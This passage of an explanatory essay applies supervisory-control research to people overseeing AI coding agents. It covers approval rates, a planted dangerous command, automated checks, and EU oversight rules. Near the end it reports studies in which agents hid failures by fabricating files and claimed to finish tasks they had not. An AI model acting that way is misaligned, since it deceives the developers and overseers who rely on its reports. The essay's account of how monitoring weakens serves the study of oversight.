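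Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey responded to the wider dispute in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review that attributes complacency to attention rather than character. When manual and automated tasks compete, people shift their attention to the manual ones, and they do this more after the automation has performed well for a while. The review found that the effect occurs in both experts and novices and that simple practice does not remove it. It also describes people who look at the relevant information but don't notice that it contradicts the automation, which a theory about how often people look can't explain.

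This account makes the word "complacency" less of an accusation, and it incorporates much of Moray and Inagaki's point about competing tasks. If people miss failures because other work draws their attention away, telling them to be more careful will probably help less than giving them less to do.

### Taking over after a failure

Even after noticing a failure, a supervisor who has been watching a task rather than doing it may take over slowly or poorly. This is called the "out-of-the-loop" problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then made the system fail. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of control they had kept before it made a large difference.

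Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of people's poorer understanding under automation was the change from actively working on information to passively receiving it. This differs from complacency, because a person can watch an automated system conscientiously and still understand the situation less well than someone who has had to make the decisions.

The damage depends on what the computer takes over. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested thirty people at various levels of automation in a simulated control task with occasional failures. People benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it worked. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Letting the computer choose between options reduced workload and improved situation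 awareness, but barely improved performance. Having the person and the computer draw up the options together was worse than leaving it to either one alone.

Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) studied the question in remote manipulation, Sheridan's original subject, using a simulated telerobot that handled nuclear materials. High levels of automation improved normal performance and reduced workload, while intermediate levels gave operators better situation awareness and better manual performance during failures. A designer would then have to choose between better performance in normal operation and better recovery from failures.

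Short periods of automation may not harm manual performance. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do a task manually for ten minutes, give it to the computer for ten, and then take it back. The subjects repeated this cycle four times, and the researchers found no significant loss of performance when they resumed manual control. These were planned handovers after short breaks, which are much easier than taking over in an emergency after months of monitoring.

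In the 2014 meta-analysis behind the "lumberjack effect", Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey ranked each design by its degree of automation, which rises with the level of automation and the number of stages automated. A higher degree reduced workload but worsened situation awareness. Situation awareness and performance after a failure were most likely to suffer once the computer began selecting actions rather than only analysing information.

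That boundary would help designers, since it suggests that a computer can safely do a lot of sorting and analysis, but it does not fit Endsley and Kaber's results very well. In their experiment, having the computer choose between options improved awareness, and having it carry out actions caused the trouble at takeover. Because the meta-analysis relied heavily on student subjects, the boundary is better as a warning than as a rule for control rooms.

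### Are two heads better than one?

Supervisory control is based on the idea that a person and a machine have complementary abilities. Brooks and Sheridan called it an illustration of the axiom that "two heads are better than one". The experiments on missed failures show how the two together can fall short of that ideal, but they do not measure how often this happens.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024). On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

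The average combines very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task seem better at telling when to trust the AI, whereas people who are bad at it overrule good advice and accept bad advice.

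The meta-analysis's result is a serious problem for the idea that a human check always helps, but it does not directly test supervisory control. In most of the experiments, the AI advised and the person decided, which is level 4 on the ten-level scale. Sheridan's supervisor and computer do different parts of the job, as in the nut-removal program, which the computer could not have managed alone. The meta-analysis excluded jobs of that kind because it required separate scores for the person and the AI working alone.

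The experiments were also published between January 2020 and mid-2023, and AI systems have become far more capable since. If the pattern still holds, giving a person the final say will lower the average quality of decisions in more tasks than before. A supervisor might still be worth having in those tasks to prevent rare but very harmful errors, which barely affect an average score. But the supervisor has to notice these errors, and gets less practice at this as the machine improves.

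## How the model is applied to people overseeing AI agents

Most of the evidence about people supervising AI agents comes from software developers, who were among the first to give agents long tasks. Studies from 2026 suggest that developers seldom watch an agent closely while it works. Researchers disagree about whether this is a reasonable way to supervise or a sign that supervision is failing.

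### Five functions become seven stages

For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues observed 19 experienced developers. Each developer brought a task from a current project, worked on it with their usual agent for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervised. The researchers used the recordings and diagrams to turn Sheridan's five functions into seven stages. They then studied 102 Reddit threads about coding agents, posted between May and August 2026, and marked 1,114 quotes about supervision in 30 of them, chosen at random. The last column of the table shows the number of quotes for each stage.

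| Stage | What the developer does | Nearest of Sheridan's functions | Quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the test of success | Plan, and the initial teaching | 204 |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning and commands as it works | Monitor | 73 |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | None | 74 |
| Review | Checks the finished work | Part of monitoring | 366 |
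| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Teaching after an intervention | 127 |
| Manual fix | Corrects the work by hand | Intervene | 40 |
| Update assets | Adds lessons to files that the agent will use next time | Learn | 230 |

Teaching shrank because agents can act on ordinary language, and only corrections remain as a stage separate from planning. SUPERMAN's operator had to plan the removal of a nut and then translate the plan into positions and force tests. A developer writes the plan in plain sentences and gives it to the agent. One participant said that "the planning itself was the teaching".

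Sheridan treated checking the result as part of monitoring, but the developers saw it as separate work, partly because many of them had not watched the agent. They started another agent, did other work or watched YouTube, then came back to judge the finished code. A plan also leaves things out, and the agent fills the gaps with guesses that may show up only in the result.

In Sheridan's cycle, the supervisor learns from experience. When the model is applied to AI agents, updating assets replaces this step. The developer changes a file of standing instructions, so the next run may go better even if the developer has learned nothing.

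Park and colleagues showed participants Sheridan's diagram before asking them to draw their own, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the drawings. The stages that resemble Sheridan's therefore support his model less than they seem to. This influence less easily explains the departures from his model, such as waiting. On Reddit, quotes about review outnumbered quotes about monitoring five to one, but people may not write about tasks in proportion to the time they spend on them. The researchers had also used a language model to find the threads with the most discussion of supervision.

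In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found something similar when they interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. They describe four forms of oversight: setting limits before giving the agent a task, planning the task with it, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing the result. The interviewees rarely monitored in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Longer tasks might then call for more monitoring, but a year later some of the Reddit users reported leaving agents to run for days.

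Review was difficult because the developers hadn't written the code and felt they had to reread all of it after each correction. They coped by taking shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summaries. Some trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject seems the riskiest shortcut, because the developer is least able to notice errors in it.

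*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of AI agents. Of these, 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. Yet 11 of the 21 preferred to check in only at key milestones. Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found supervision demanding even when their workload fell.

### Approval requests and a planted command

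Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run every command without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but a count of interruptions doesn't measure how many problems people missed. Among business customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on the most complex.

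Users also object after an agent has acted. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real sessions with coding agents, reports that users interrupted or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. Pushback was much more common than interruption.

People pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents and only 3% of its requests to run a command.

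Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people would notice a harmful command, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

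These figures also show how little the testers would have added to the automated check. It missed 116 commands, and testers refused six of those, or about 5%. In the formula for combined detection from the complacency experiments, *r* is 0.890 and *d* is 0.052:

0.890 + 0.110 × 0.052 ≈ 0.896

Adding the person raises the detection rate by about half a percentage point. This estimate assumes that people would be no more alert if the check had already handled most requests, so it may underestimate how much they add.

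Anthropic sells the product, so it had a reason to want this result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and a developer might take more care with a real database. But Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

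In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default. The check returns control to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In effect, the company has given most of the monitoring to a second machine. Some of the Reddit users had done the same by having one company's agent review another's work.

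### Control before and after the work

An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) remarked that following an agent too closely can defeat the purpose of using one. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this thought into a philosophical argument in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Approving every action takes away the autonomy that made the agent useful, but if the supervisor looks only at overall patterns, harm can build up before anyone sees it. The supervisor should therefore put more effort into instructions beforehand and inspection afterwards, an approach Baum and colleagues call anticipatory oversight. In Sheridan's terms, this means more planning, teaching and learning. The supervisor still monitors and intervenes, but specifies in advance when the agent has to stop and ask.

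The main example is an agent that handles correspondence for a researcher who leads a group. It deals with dozens of items an hour, drafting replies and declining meetings. Each refusal is reasonable by itself because the time is taken or the topic seems minor. But over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students asking for supervision, who tend to write at short notice. The researcher cares a great deal about her students and would object to this pattern, but she couldn't see it from any single refusal.

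If an agent handles 40 items an hour and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all takes her 20 minutes of every hour. Baum and colleagues would have her write down the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and when it should refer a decision to her. She might tell it to protect time for students and to ask before refusing the same student twice. At the end of the week, she would look for patterns and revise the instructions.

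The argument draws on an account of "meaningful human control" by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two conditions. The first, **tracking**, is that the system would act differently if the relevant human reasons were different. The second, **tracing**, is that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it. The correspondence agent tracks the researcher's immediate reasons for refusing a meeting but not her broader commitment to her students.

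The choice between checking every action and checking only patterns is less stark than Baum and colleagues suggest. A developer can check in at milestones, and an automated check can examine every command without using anyone's attention. Baum and colleagues allow automatic safeguards, so their argument is best understood as a case against constant *human* monitoring. They offer no evidence that better instructions lead to fewer harmful results. Park and colleagues leave a related question, whether more planning means fewer corrections, to future research.

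Written instructions and regular inspections may also give only an illusion of control, since a company could produce all the documents without changing how the agent behaves. Baum and colleagues concede this and claim only that their requirements make such pretence easier to detect. Dhanorkar and colleagues recorded developers taking shortcuts that make the worry more serious, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it did. The researcher in the example has control only if the records of what the agent did are short enough for her to read and she compares them with her instructions.

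### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents erodes the skill needed for careful inspection: "Oversight degrades the overseer." They extend Bainbridge's argument that operators lose their skill by watching. A developer who delegates coding gets less practice at finding evidence and working through problems, and long runs of approval requests are tiring.

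They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's approvals to evaluate and train AI systems. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends this. Such summaries make later supervisors even less likely to look closely.

The evidence is stronger for lapses of attention than for loss of skill. In Anthropic's test, people became much worse at refusing dangerous commands over a single session, which suggests fatigue or habit. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for loss of skill comes largely from self-reports and from research into other uses of AI and automation, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones, which doesn't suggest a loss of skill, though some interruptions may be unnecessary.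 Losing skill would matter, because Anthropic found that among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with novices.

Mitchell and colleagues want companies that build agents to group related changes into one review and request approval only for consequential actions. At important moments, the software could ask people to record their own judgement before showing them the agent's. Employers would schedule breaks and regular practice without AI, and avoid output targets that discourage careful checking. They could also plant known errors in an agent's work and give anyone who misses them a rest or more training. Anthropic's dangerous command was a test of this kind. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers in this way is workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike software that slows them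 down. People could also start clicking through the extra questions without thinking, so the questions would have to be rare.

They answer three opposing views:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.
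- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They accept that these help, but people need attention to use them, and a convincing explanation can increase misplaced trust.
- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences cannot correct for the poor judgement of the people who supply them.

The reply about explanations is the most persuasive, because the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had plans and reasoning to read and mostly skimmed them. Mitchell and colleagues say less about leaving most of the monitoring to another machine. Their remedies include automated checks, but as a supplement to human review.

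### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A coding or correspondence agent does not fall under it merely by being an agent. Where Article 14 applies, the company that provides the system has to design it so that overseers can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies
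- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces
- intervene, or stop it safely

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

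Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with these requirements because inspection helps people understand the agent, and the conditions for stopping and asking bring in someone who can override it. This seems reasonable for harms that build up slowly, like the neglect of the students. For sudden harm, a stop button is useful only if something alerts the person in time. Baum and colleagues do not say whether an agent that fell short of their standard would breach Article 14.

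Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but don't address whether people can realistically do it. Every tester had the power to refuse the planted command, for example, but 86% approved it.

### Where the analogy with industrial machines weakens

Baum and colleagues point out that Sheridan developed his model for physical systems, where people could establish what had happened. SUPERMAN ran the program its operator had built, and a force reading showed whether the nut had come off. A coding agent, by contrast, chooses most of its own steps. Its code may pass every test and still be hard to maintain or differ from what the developer wanted. Judging the code can therefore take much of the skill needed to write it.

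Plant instruments can mislead an operator, but an AI agent can also select what it reports. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. Supervisors therefore need evidence independent of the agent's account. The agent's written reasoning isn't enough either because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, it may not reflect what drove the agent's actions. It would be even less useful if agents began solving hard problems without writing down their reasoning.

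In other ways, agents suit the model better than the early robots did. SUPERMAN could only beep and halt when it hit something. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Brooks and Sheridan's model of a boss with subordinates also fits a developer and an agent quite well, but Baum and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on that comparison. Human subordinates bring professional training and unwritten knowledge of the organisation, and a manager can ask whether they understand why something matters. With an agent, the supervisor has to write much of this down and can't be sure that a conversation will correct a misunderstanding.

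### Competence or responsibility

Sheridan's main reason for having a human supervisor is that designers cannot foresee everything. This reason holds only while people handle the unexpected better than machines do. The test with the planted dangerous command weakens it for routine approvals, but is poor evidence about how people handle surprises, because designers can anticipate such a command.

The argument from responsibility does not depend on who catches more errors. In Baum and colleagues' view, a researcher who delegated her correspondence to an agent owes an explanation to a student who lost supervision, even if the researcher did everything her role required. She may not deserve blame. A more accurate agent would give people fewer reasons to ask for explanations, but someone would still owe them one when they had reason to ask.

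Whether students should come before journalists is also a question of values, and the answer depends on the researcher's priorities and the obligations of her job. A very capable agent might predict her choice better than she could describe it in writing, but that would not give it the authority to change her priorities.

Responsibility is a poor reason to keep a supervisor who has no real control, since that person would be little more than a scapegoat. Baum and colleagues accept this and say organisations should hold back high-risk agents until people can oversee them properly. The argument from responsibility also doesn't justify keeping people in every task they now do. A developer can choose the goal and answer for the result without approving 120 commands one at a time. A machine could do most of that monitoring, but someone would have to check that the machine was working, which is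 the problem Bainbridge raised about alarms.
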